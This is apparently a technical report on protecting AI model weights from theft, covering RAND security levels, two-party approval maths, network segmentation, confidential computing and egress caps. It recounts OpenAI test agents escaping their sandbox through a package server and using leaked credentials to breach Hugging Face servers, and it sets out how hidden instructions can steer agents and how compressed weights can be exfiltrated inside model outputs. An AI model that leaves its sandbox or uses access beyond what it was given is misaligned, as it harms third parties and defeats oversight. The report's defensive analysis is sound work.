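AI does not explain the decline. Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, and Mandiant does not believe AI directly caused breaches in 2025.

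### If new flaws become cheap

RAND grades attackers on the assumption that new flaws are scarce and expensive. Finding one takes a specialist, and each use risks revealing it, so an attacker saves it for a valuable target.

The cost of finding a flaw affects which ransomware attacks are profitable. Multiplying Verizon's median ransom by the share of victims who pay gives roughly $43,000 for each successful attack. A criminal who used a flaw against only one victim would therefore lose money if it cost $100,000 to find, but make a large profit if it cost $1,000. Criminals already recover high costs by using one flaw against hundreds of companies. If flaws become cheap to find, they can afford to look for one in a single company's systems, and commodity attackers can attempt what RAND expected only from mid-tier attackers.

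Bribing an employee would cost as much as before. RAND's SL3 defences, designed for an intruder who already has partial access, should hold up better than SL2. A developer that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers has the most reason to reconsider that choice.

There is good evidence that finding new flaws is getting easier. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for new flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a task at the highest difficulty level. The older model did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult tasks are for models, but the newer model did better at all three levels.

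### An intrusion into OpenAI

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (their online names) write that they began on 23 July by examining how OpenAI's help forum handled uploaded images. A flaw in an image-reading component gave them control of the forum, which the software company Discourse runs for OpenAI. An error in OpenAI's single sign-on then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including OpenAI employees.

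One employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's internal code. On 25 July, less than 72 hours after starting, the researchers used the account to propose a harmless change to an internal repository, and then stopped. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report. It paid them $6,500 for finding the sign-on error, but noted that its bounty programme did not allow testing on the forum.

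The 72-hour figure slightly understates the time the method takes, since the team had already spent months researching AI companies and had examined Discourse before. The researchers were also skilled, so the case doesn't show what a beginner could do with AI. But Claude did a lot of the work. Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but could not produce a reliable attack on the forum software. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released Opus 5, the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight.

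Promptly installing every update from Debian, the version of Linux that supplied the forum's copy of the component, might not have prevented this. The component's makers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they did not label the change as a security fix, and Debian had not carried it over. AI is well suited to finding such gaps, for attackers and defenders alike, because it can compare a program's published changes with the copy a company runs.

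### The Zero Energy test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test how well AI models can attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

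In one test, a model starts on a computer connected to a network but has no login details for that network. It must gain administrator control of the research department's Windows machines without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

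The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also lists the test conditions, most of which helped the models:

| Test condition | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Helped |
| Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Helped |
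| A Windows feature that protects stored login data was off | Helped |
| A router error let the models reach internal services directly | Helped |
| The machines had no updates from September 2026 or later | Helped |
| The network had no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems | Hindered |
| The models had no human guidance and a limited budget | Hindered |

At $168 a run, the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest grade would pay for five attempts, and the $10,000 budget of the next grade would pay for 59. This calculation leaves out the cost of getting a model without safeguards. The task also ended at administrator control, so the models never had to move terabytes out of the network. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence about the third step of the intrusion described at the start, gaining wider access, but provides little evidence about the fifth, moving the data out.

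### Leaked keys at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026 while trying to find answers to a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was running the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public data set and shared them with the other agents.

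The agents combined these credentials with new flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Even agents that could find new flaws used leaked keys where possible, so cancelling old keys is still worthwhile. Other developers' models also reached real systems during tests last summer, mostly by basic means such as exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

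OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after the agents first got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised there was no need to stop it.

### What criminals can use now

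Most criminals can't use GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but they can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and remove any safeguards. AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking in 2025, and less far behind in its later tests. It warned that the leading models' most recent gains might be harder to copy. If the lag of 6 to 10 months held, criminals could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers sometime in 2027.

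Criminals already use weaker models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software made for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and for now AI mainly lets them exploit these faster and at more companies.

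### Which controls hold up

AI gives attackers skill and saves them time, so it weakens controls that work because attackers lack either. It should weaken controls less when they depend on cryptography, another person's consent or the capacity of a cable.

| Control | Why it stops or slows an intruder | Against an intruder with capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly patching | Building an attack used to take weeks | Fails if AI can build one overnight |
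| Complicated internal systems | A newcomer needs time to learn them | Weakens, because an agent can explore them day and night |
| Staff who review alerts | People can keep up with a human intruder | Weakens unless software can cut off access by itself |
| Short login sessions | A stolen token expires before anyone uses it | Weakens, because an agent can use it at once |
| Hardware keys | Nobody can forge the signature | Hold, unless the login system has a flaw |
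| Two-party authorisation | A second employee has to agree | Holds, unless the intruder can switch off the rule or deceive the second employee |
| Egress limits | Terabytes take a long time to cross a narrow link | Hold, unless the intruder controls the equipment that sets the limit |

This ranking is inferred from how the controls work, since no public study seems to have tested each one against AI agents. The exceptions in the last three rows are serious. OpenAI's sign-on error let the Hacktron team into employees' accounts through the forum, and a hardware key at the normal login page would probably not have stopped them. A developer should therefore look for flaws first in the programs that enforce these three controls, and keep those programs small enough to check thoroughly.

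### Whether AI favours the defender

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman writes that he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers if defenders act soon. He reasons that the same models can find flaws for either side, but defenders can get the strongest models first because OpenAI releases its hacking capabilities to trusted defenders. Open models follow a few months later, and he urges companies to use that time. Defenders can also show a model their source code and settings, which most attackers can't see. Later, models may write much safer code and prove mathematically that it is secure.

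Brockman gives his own website as an example. ChatGPT found 13 problems there in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. OpenAI sells such tools, though Brockman says competitors' products would do as well.

Some of the evidence supports him. In a two-week exercise, AISI used leading models to search a test copy of its own research platform for errors, and found and fixed several real ones. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project recently patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws.

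But a fix protects nobody until companies install it, and Verizon's figures suggest that they fix about four of the listed flaws a year, however many there are. If a typical company's list doubled to 32 and it kept the same pace, it would fix only 13% of them. Each published fix also shows attackers where to look. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will help attackers more for now, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A company can't risk its AI agent breaking the payroll system, while an attacker whose agent breaks something can move on to the next target. Brockman was the sole owner of his website, so he could approve every change himself.

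An AI developer is much better placed than the typical company in Verizon's data because it has the best models, often before anyone else, and skilled engineers to check their work. Brockman's argument is therefore convincing for code that the developer writes and runs itself, but weaker for software from suppliers, as the forum's image component showed. Better models also don't help if staff don't act on what they find. Brockman reports that AI now does the first review of almost all OpenAI's security alerts, but on 27 June a person at OpenAI decided to let the test continue despite a correct alert.

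### Patching in hours

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by advising companies to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few companies can do that for every machine, so an AI developer should start with the machines that outsiders can reach and those with a path to the model weights.

That includes the gateways that staff connect through. Attackers increasingly target such devices because the devices often can't run ordinary monitoring software. Mandiant found malware that had stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. A company that discovers such an intrusion may have no record of how the attacker got in, so companies need to store these devices' logs separately and keep them longer.

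Isolation limits what an intruder gains from a flaw, even in the days before a fix exists, when fast patching can't help. After Hacktron's report, Discourse fixed the image component and began running image processing in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with little access to the rest of the system. An intruder who exploits another flaw of that kind should reach only the sandbox, not the whole forum. The same approach can protect model weights, if few programs can read them and none of those programs handle files from strangers.

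## Restricting who and what can reach the weights

Staff at a research company often start with broad access to its models. A researcher studying a trained model copies the file to a convenient server and opens it with standard tools. Inference servers, backup jobs and testing programs read the same files. Even RAND's SL2 lets the whole development team reach the weights, provided the company logs their access and blocks or tracks down copies that break its storage rules. An intruder who takes over any of these accounts or programs can read every file that the account or program can.

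RAND's first recommendations are to keep fewer copies, authorise fewer people, and give researchers ways to use a model without reading its file.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Under SL3, a company keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service. Employees can't make another copy on their own. Copying a whole model to a new data centre, for example, requires approval from several people each time, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The machines that store the weights don't run any software that is less secure, and the company doesn't share them with other organisations.

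Cutting the number of readers is harder, because much research needs more than typing questions into a model. RAND suggests three kinds of access that make copying difficult:

- *Reviewed functions.* The security team approves a few functions that work on the model. To fine-tune it, for example, a researcher could use one function that runs an input through the model and returns the result, and another that passes corrections back.
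- *A sealed server.* Up to 100 people can run any code they like next to the weights, but the server limits how much data comes out.
- *An isolated room.* Up to 50 people can work freely with the weights on computers with no outside connection, in a room where guards stop anyone carrying electronic storage in or out.

RAND would let only 20 people make copies of the weights.

Reviewing the functions takes skill, because a function can leak the weights without copying the file. If it returns one weight at a time, an engineer can call it repeatedly to collect them all. If it lets the engineer choose the formula that scores the model's output, the engineer can write one that reveals the weights.

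Many popular tools for debugging models or studying their internals need to read the full weights. They don't fit any of RAND's three options as they stand, so a company has to rebuild them or move that work into the isolated room.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the lost work. The limits of 100, 50 and 20 are a compromise between these views, and no experiment supports those exact numbers.

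### One request under two-party authorisation

Some people will still occasionally need direct access to the weights. For example, if a model starts giving garbled answers after a move to new servers, an engineer might need two hours with its files to find out why.

1. *Request.* She names the model, the action and the time she needs, and touches her hardware key to prove who she is.
2. *Reason.* She explains the fault and links to the report of it.
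3. *Second approver.* A colleague who knows the work reads the request, checks it with her and approves it with his own key. The software won't accept an approval from her account.
4. *Permission.* The system lets her account do that one task for two hours.
5. *Log entry.* It records the request, the approval and everything she does, in a log that nobody can edit.
6. *Expiry.* After two hours the permission ends automatically.

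Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system with the same core elements: a physical key, a written justification, a second person's approval at the time of the request, and permission that expires. RAND would add a review by security staff, even if it causes a significant delay.

The third step stops an intruder who has stolen the engineer's session, and his request may alert her colleague. But the rule can fail in several ways.

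The most common weakness is routine approval. A colleague who gets twenty requests a day and has never seen a bad one will stop reading them. There seems to be no public figure for how often approvers catch a false request, but a company can measure this by having its security team send some. It can also reduce the number of requests by moving everyday research to the restricted interfaces.

An administrator may be able to avoid the rule by switching it off, adding a second account of their own as an approver, or opening the storage directly. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the rule for security-related code, whether through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files or a known flaw. Changing the rule should therefore also require two people. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code, and staff must sign each change cryptographically. In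 May 2025 it said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, without giving a number.

One attacker may also control two accounts and use one to approve the other's request. This is plausible even for a criminal with no particular target. In May 2026, malicious TanStack packages infected two OpenAI employees' computers in a single attack.

Programs such as inference servers need standing permission to load the weights, because they may restart at night when nobody is available to approve access. An intruder who can change such a program doesn't have to request access, so RAND also requires two people to approve every update to sensitive code.

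### How much a second approver helps

Nevo's calculation for dishonest employees also applies to stolen accounts. If *n* people can reach the weights, and each has an independent probability *p* of having their account stolen during a year, the chance that at least one account is stolen that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an illustrative *p* of 1%, the chance is 99.3% with 500 people and 22.2% with 25.

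Under two-party authorisation, the attacker needs two accounts. If everyone with access can approve everyone else's requests, any two accounts are enough, and the chance of compromising at least two is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. If only five other people can approve requests, and they can't make any, the attacker needs one account from each group, and the chance of compromising at least one in each is [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵].

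| People with access | One account is enough | Any two accounts | One account and one of five separate approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

A second approver hardly helps when 500 people can approve one another's requests, because an attacker can expect to compromise about five of them in a year. Limiting who can approve helps much more in a group of that size. But five approvers handling requests from 500 people would soon approve them without reading, so a company probably has to reduce both the number of people who can make requests and the number who can approve them.

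The table's figures are correct only if approvers catch every false request. If they let one in five through, and an intruder tries once from each account he compromises, his chance of success among 25 people is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)²⁵, or 4.9%, even if he never controls an approver. If he can keep trying without anyone noticing, his chance rises back towards 22%. A refused request should therefore trigger an investigation.

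Independence is the weakest assumption. Colleagues install the same packages and use the same login system, so one malicious update or one flaw can expose many of them at once. An intruder with one person's account can also use it to deceive the next. If there were a 1% yearly chance of a single event that opened accounts in both groups, the lowest figure in the table would nearly double, from 1.1% to 2.1%. Approvers protect best if they use separate computers for approvals and work in a different team. (An employee who decides to steal the weights doesn't need to compromise his own account, and screening and monitoring have to deal with him.)

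### Dividing the network

Network segmentation splits a company's network into zones and blocks traffic between them except along approved routes. An intruder on an office laptop then can't send a login request to the weight store without first finding a route that leads there and taking over whatever controls that route.

One wrong setting can undo these restrictions. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a router error let the AI models reach internal services that should have been out of range. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes a useful safeguard: after someone changes the infrastructure code, an automatic test can check that machines that should not be able to exchange traffic still can't.

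Such tests don't cover misuse of the permitted routes. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, they went through the server that supplied their software packages, a connection the environment needed. A zone that holds weights should have very few such routes, and the programs at each end need the same scrutiny as the interfaces to the weights.

AI agents inside a company also count as readers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access, which made exposure of sensitive data more likely, though the model had no permission to manage access controls. Outsiders may be able to steer an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. An agent that works with an engineer's permissions should therefore count towards *n* in the calculation above and should never be the second approver.

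### Encryption in storage and in use

Encryption protects the weights only from people who can't get the key. RAND asks for 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2, but no criminal can guess a key of either length. SL2's requirement that the company keep its keys in a dedicated management system is more useful, because the system can deny a request for a key and record who made it.

| Protection | Whom it stops | Who still gets through |
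|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | A thief with a stolen disk or a copied backup | Anyone whose account or program can get the key |
| Encryption in transit | Someone listening on the network | An intruder at either end |
| Segmentation | An intruder in another part of the network | An intruder who controls a permitted route |
| Confidential computing | The cloud provider's administrators and other customers | An intruder who controls the approved program |

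Confidential computing protects the weights while a server is using them, when they would otherwise be readable in its memory. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software inside it and signs the fingerprint. The developer can check the signed fingerprint and release the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is the version the developer approved.

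Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to these, but sources disagree on whether it encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights stay encrypted there. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, write that the hardware controls who can read the memory but does not encrypt it, so someone who physically probes the device may recover the weights. Jain and colleagues are probably right, because the encryption that Asad and Grunseid describe in detail covers only data moving to, from or between GPUs. Even without memory encryption, the hardware would block a dishonest cloud administrator working through software.

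In 2024, RAND placed confidential computing at SL4 and judged it not ready for everyday use, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. It has since become much more practical. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with and without it on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs:

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering users, well-configured software | About 1–3% |
| Answering users, standard or badly matched software | 30–40% |
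| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In an artificial test that sent about 181 commands for every step of the model's output, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4%. Training is slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

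Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Jain and colleagues cite a figure of 10–20% from earlier studies. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly steady loss of capacity on Nvidia's older H100, and the larger of the two models it tested reached its limit under a lighter load with the protection than without it.

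All these results concern speed. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether an attacker could break the protection, and they measured only one server. A model spread over many racks also sends data across ordinary network links, which the GPU maker's encryption doesn't cover, and a single machine without the feature leaves a gap in the protection.

For an AI developer that rents computers from several providers, confidential computing is worth an overhead of a few per cent, even if the developer aims only for SL3, because it keeps the providers' administrators away from the weights. It does little against an intruder who tricks an engineer over the phone, because that intruder gets in through software the developer has approved. Some researchers hope to go further with hardware that holds the weights and never releases them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes such hardware-enforced protection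 in its research agenda.

### Scrambling GPU memory

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, software meant to make copied GPU memory useless. Normally a program stores each part of a model in one continuous block, in a predictable order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM scatters the pieces at random and keeps the record of their locations in the software that runs the model. It also fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

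The researchers copied GPU memory using a known attack and tried to reassemble the models. In about eight hours, they rebuilt models of up to 11 GB without CloakLM but could not rebuild even a 64 MB model with it. A 64 MB model fills 32 memory pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. The tests did not include a cleverer attacker, who would look for clues in the weights themselves instead of trying every order. The tests therefore don't establish the researchers' stated goal of making it as expensive to rebuild a model as to train a new one.

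CloakLM caused no measurable delay in answering users. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add roughly 18 minutes for a terabyte if the delay grew in proportion. Scrambling the memory took about another 1.5 seconds per GPU. The test models had 8 to 30 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than a leading model. CloakLM's protection also depends on the attacker not having taken over the server's own software, which is the route most criminals would use. A developer worried mainly about criminals should therefore restrict access to the weights before adopting CloakLM.

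### Measurements and expert judgement

Nobody has measured how much any of these controls reduces weight theft. Too few thefts are known to compare developers that restrict access with those that don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counted no confirmed public case up to December 2025, evidently leaving out the leaks that RAND recorded.

The measured results in this area cover the speed of confidential computing and CloakLM's performance against two known attacks. The case for limiting read access and requiring a second approver rests on arithmetic, which is sound but uses guessed inputs, and on the judgement of RAND's experts. Those experts agreed more about which controls belong on the list than about which matter most, so their judgement is a better guide to what a developer should have than to what it should build first.

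A developer can get better evidence about its own systems by hiring people to attack them. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team that can see the design and the code and that also acts as a dishonest employee. RAND adds deliberate attempts to steal the weights only at SL4. A developer could try this sooner, using a worthless file with the same size and storage rules as a real model, and record which control stopped the team and how long it took anyone to notice.

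## Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who can read the weights still has to transfer them out, and limiting how fast data can leave gives the security team more time to notice the theft and stop it.

### Large weights and small answers

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 2 terabytes. Its answers are tiny by comparison. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes.

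Suppose one server produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users. At about 4.5 bytes of text per token, it sends out 0.36 megabits per second, and at that rate sending 2 terabytes would take about 17 months. A company could cap the server's outgoing data rate slightly above that level without its users noticing.

The advantage disappears when one cap covers a whole service. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users, who would together receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the size of the weights. A cap loose enough for that traffic would let an attacker copy the weights out in about 16 hours, so developers have to place caps close to the machines that hold the weights.

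Caps also don't protect small secrets. A cloud key or a description of the model's architecture can leave in a moment under any cap a company could work with.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it does | How a thief might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination rule | Refuses every outgoing connection except those to listed addresses | Send the data through a listed address |
| Rate cap | Limits the bits that leave each second | Wait |
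| Volume cap | Limits the total that leaves in a day or a month | Wait longer, or spread the theft over several machines |
| Storage restriction | Stops anyone writing weights to storage outside the company's control | Send the data over the network instead |

Engineers call this kind of destination rule "deny by default". A machine that holds weights needs few outside connections, so its list of allowed destinations can be short. But each destination on the list is a possible way out, as the package server was for OpenAI's escaped agents.

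A volume cap suits a server whose traffic comes in bursts. If the server may send 20 gigabytes a day, it can answer a rush of users at full speed, but a thief needs 100 days to take 2 terabytes. The software can also block the server when it reaches the cap, so nobody has to recognise a theft.

Storage restrictions cover a route that the other three may miss. A cloud provider can copy a file from one customer's storage to another's over its own network, so the copy never passes through the outbound connection that the developer has capped. Anthropic uses its cloud providers' policy tools to prevent staff and programs from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

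An intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise a cap set only in software, but not the limit of a cable or device that physically can't carry more than 10 megabits per second. RAND calls for hardware output limits only at SL4, but a developer aiming for SL3 can get some of the benefit by having separate staff, with separate accounts, run the equipment that enforces the cap.

### How long a theft takes

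Sending a file of *S* bytes under a cap of *B* bits per second takes *T* = 8*S*/*B* seconds, because a byte contains eight bits. The table applies this formula to a model with a trillion parameters. The model size and the caps are illustrative because developers publish neither.

| How the thief stores the model | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
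|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter (2 terabytes) | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

Shrinking the model to the size in the second row takes no special skill, because companies often run models at reduced precision to save memory. A developer should therefore plan for the smaller file even if it stores its own copy at 16 bits.

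A cap of 1 gigabit per second gives very little protection. A thief who starts at midnight would finish before the morning shift arrives, so stopping the theft would depend on software that blocks the transfer automatically or on staff who act overnight.

### The chance that nobody notices

Suppose the security team has a probability *p* of discovering the transfer on each day it runs. If the days are independent, a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If we assume *p* is 5%, about 39% of 18.5-day thefts and about 79% of 4.6-day thefts go unnoticed. Brown and colleagues use the same formula.

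The 5% daily chance of discovery is a guess with some support. Mandiant's median of 14 days before discovery corresponds to about 4.8% a day, if the chance is the same every day. But that median comes from break-ins at all kinds of companies, and it includes days when the intruder was moving no data.

The assumption that each day brings an independent chance of detection is also doubtful. If the monitoring software has no rule that matches the transfer, it will probably miss it every day. If there is a 30% chance that the software lacks such a rule, the share of 18.5-day thefts that go unnoticed rises from 39% to 57%, and lowering the rate cap can't bring it below 30%. A volume cap that automatically blocks the server would still work, because it counts bytes regardless of their content.

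An intruder may also send data more slowly than the cap allows, to look ordinary. At a tenth of the speed, the transfer takes ten times as long, so slowing down lowers the overall risk of discovery only if the daily chance of discovery falls by more than a factor of ten. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link between speed and detection.

A developer could estimate *p* by staging thefts of a worthless file, as suggested above, but it would need to stage many. If the security team caught one of 20 day-long transfers, the best estimate would be 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%.

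### Compressing the model before sending it

A thief can compress a stolen model further than any normal service would, send it out, and then repair the damage with some additional training. Brown and colleagues tested this by reducing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

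The next table assumes that the result would carry over to a trillion parameters and that the daily chance of discovery is still 5%. The last column gives the cap at which the developer would catch 90% of thefts, found by setting *T* to ln 0.1 / ln 0.95, or about 45 days.

| How the thief stores the model | Time at 10 megabits per second | Thefts unnoticed | Cap needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
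| 16 bits per parameter | 18.5 days | 39% | 4.1 megabits per second |
| 4 bits per parameter | 4.6 days | 79% | 1.0 megabit per second |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 1.3 days | 93% | 0.3 megabits per second |

The last figure is slightly below the 0.36 megabits per second that the single server in the earlier example needs to send its answers. If leading models compress this well, a rate cap on its own can't catch 90% of thefts without slowing the service. The developer would also have to raise the daily chance of discovery or restrict where the server's traffic can go.

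It isn't clear that they compress this well. A model with 7 billion parameters lost 22 points on the same test at 1.52 bits per parameter, and 5 points at 3.01 bits, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They also found signs that larger models are easier to shrink, and suggest that one with 70 billion parameters might go down to 0.1 bits per parameter. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a trillion-parameter model in under three hours at 10 megabits per second. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not run the model to see whether it still worked.

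Compression also requires the thief to do heavy computation on machines he has broken into, where somebody may notice it, and to have enough hardware afterwards to train a very large model. Most commodity attackers would struggle with both. A mid-tier attacker with a buyer might manage, so a careful developer should treat the compression in the 1.15-bit row as possible when it sets its caps.

Developers can do little to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model for this purpose and increased its compressed size by 3% to 10%. That increase would lengthen a theft from 1.3 days to about 1.5.

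### Services that send pictures, sound and video

Strict destination rules prevent the intruder from sending the file directly to his own server. Brown and colleagues assume the defender also inspects outgoing traffic to check that it looks like ordinary answers. The intruder then has to hide pieces of the model inside answers to accounts he controls. The time this takes depends on how much data each account normally receives.

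Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assume the intruder controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of each answer for hidden data. The table gives the times at those upper limits, with and without 32-fold compression. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could not be compressed that much without a clear loss of quality.

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size model | Compressed 32-fold |
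|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The text and one picture | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Few criminals could run 200,000 accounts without attracting attention, and with 2,000 accounts the times in the table would be 100 times longer. The exact figures matter less than the difference between types of service. It is very hard to steal data this way from a service that sends only text, but one that sends a lot of video gives a thief plenty of room to hide it.

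The estimated risk also depends heavily on the daily chance of discovery. Brown and colleagues assume only 0.1%, reasoning that the intruder would adjust his activity to stay hidden. At that rate, 83% of the 188-day thefts would succeed, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if the daily chance were 5%.

They suggest keeping the language model on machines that send out only text, while separate machines turn the text into speech or pictures. If the link between the two groups were capped, an intruder on the language model's servers would face the times in the first row. This is harder to arrange for a model that produces sound or pictures itself, because those outputs have to leave the machines that hold its weights.

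### Transfers the company has to allow

Developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to send model weights out. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so copies of each new model have to reach several places. Each 2-terabyte copy would take 18.5 days to send at 10 megabits per second, but less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

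A developer therefore needs a fast route for its own transfers, and an intruder who gains control of that route can bypass the cap. The route should stay closed until a second employee approves a transfer of one named file to one named destination, and then close again automatically. The developer can also encrypt the file first and release the key only to approved software at the destination, so that anyone who diverts a copy on the way can't read it.

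After the transfer, the partner's limits matter as much as the developer's. In May 2025 Anthropic said that partners must have equivalent security controls and named nine, including multifactor authentication, audit logs and approval for access. Egress limits were not among them. Partners may well have egress limits anyway, since published lists like this are rarely complete, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

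If a copy does leak, a hidden mark in the weights could show where it came from. Brown and colleagues added a 128-bit mark that could record when and where someone made a copy, and it survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A developer with copies at four providers could use such a mark to identify which one to investigate, though it can't prevent the theft.

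### Many slow channels at once

If each machine has its own cap, an intruder who controls *n* machines can send from all of them at once and cut the time to 8*S*/(*nB*). A hundred machines, each capped at 10 megabits per second, can together send 1 gigabit per second, which reduces the 18.5-day theft to 4.4 hours. The company therefore also needs to cap the combined traffic leaving the zone that holds the weights.

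The combined cap can also fail if the company keeps weights at several sites. A thief with access to two of them could take half the file from each, and each site would record only half the transfer. Keeping fewer copies reduces this risk, as does collecting the traffic records from all sites in one place.

### Drives that someone carries out

A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Good portable drives can copy one gigabyte per second, fast enough to fill 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes without sending any data over the network. Brown and colleagues leave theft by portable drive out of their model.

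Stopping someone from carrying out a drive requires physical protection. A developer can disable the sockets on machines that hold weights, encrypt their disks, keep a record of every drive and destroy old ones. Anthropic's controls include securely destroying storage media. According to its public safety roadmap, the company added data-centre security to its goals in October 2026 because it is building more data centres of its own. The target date for this group of improvements is July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). To carry out a drive, an outside criminal would have to break into the building or recruit someone who works there.

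### Exceptions that stay open

Every exception to a destination rule adds a chance of error, such as the open internet access behind the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the test environment's settings. When it checked its own recent tests, it found other wrong settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

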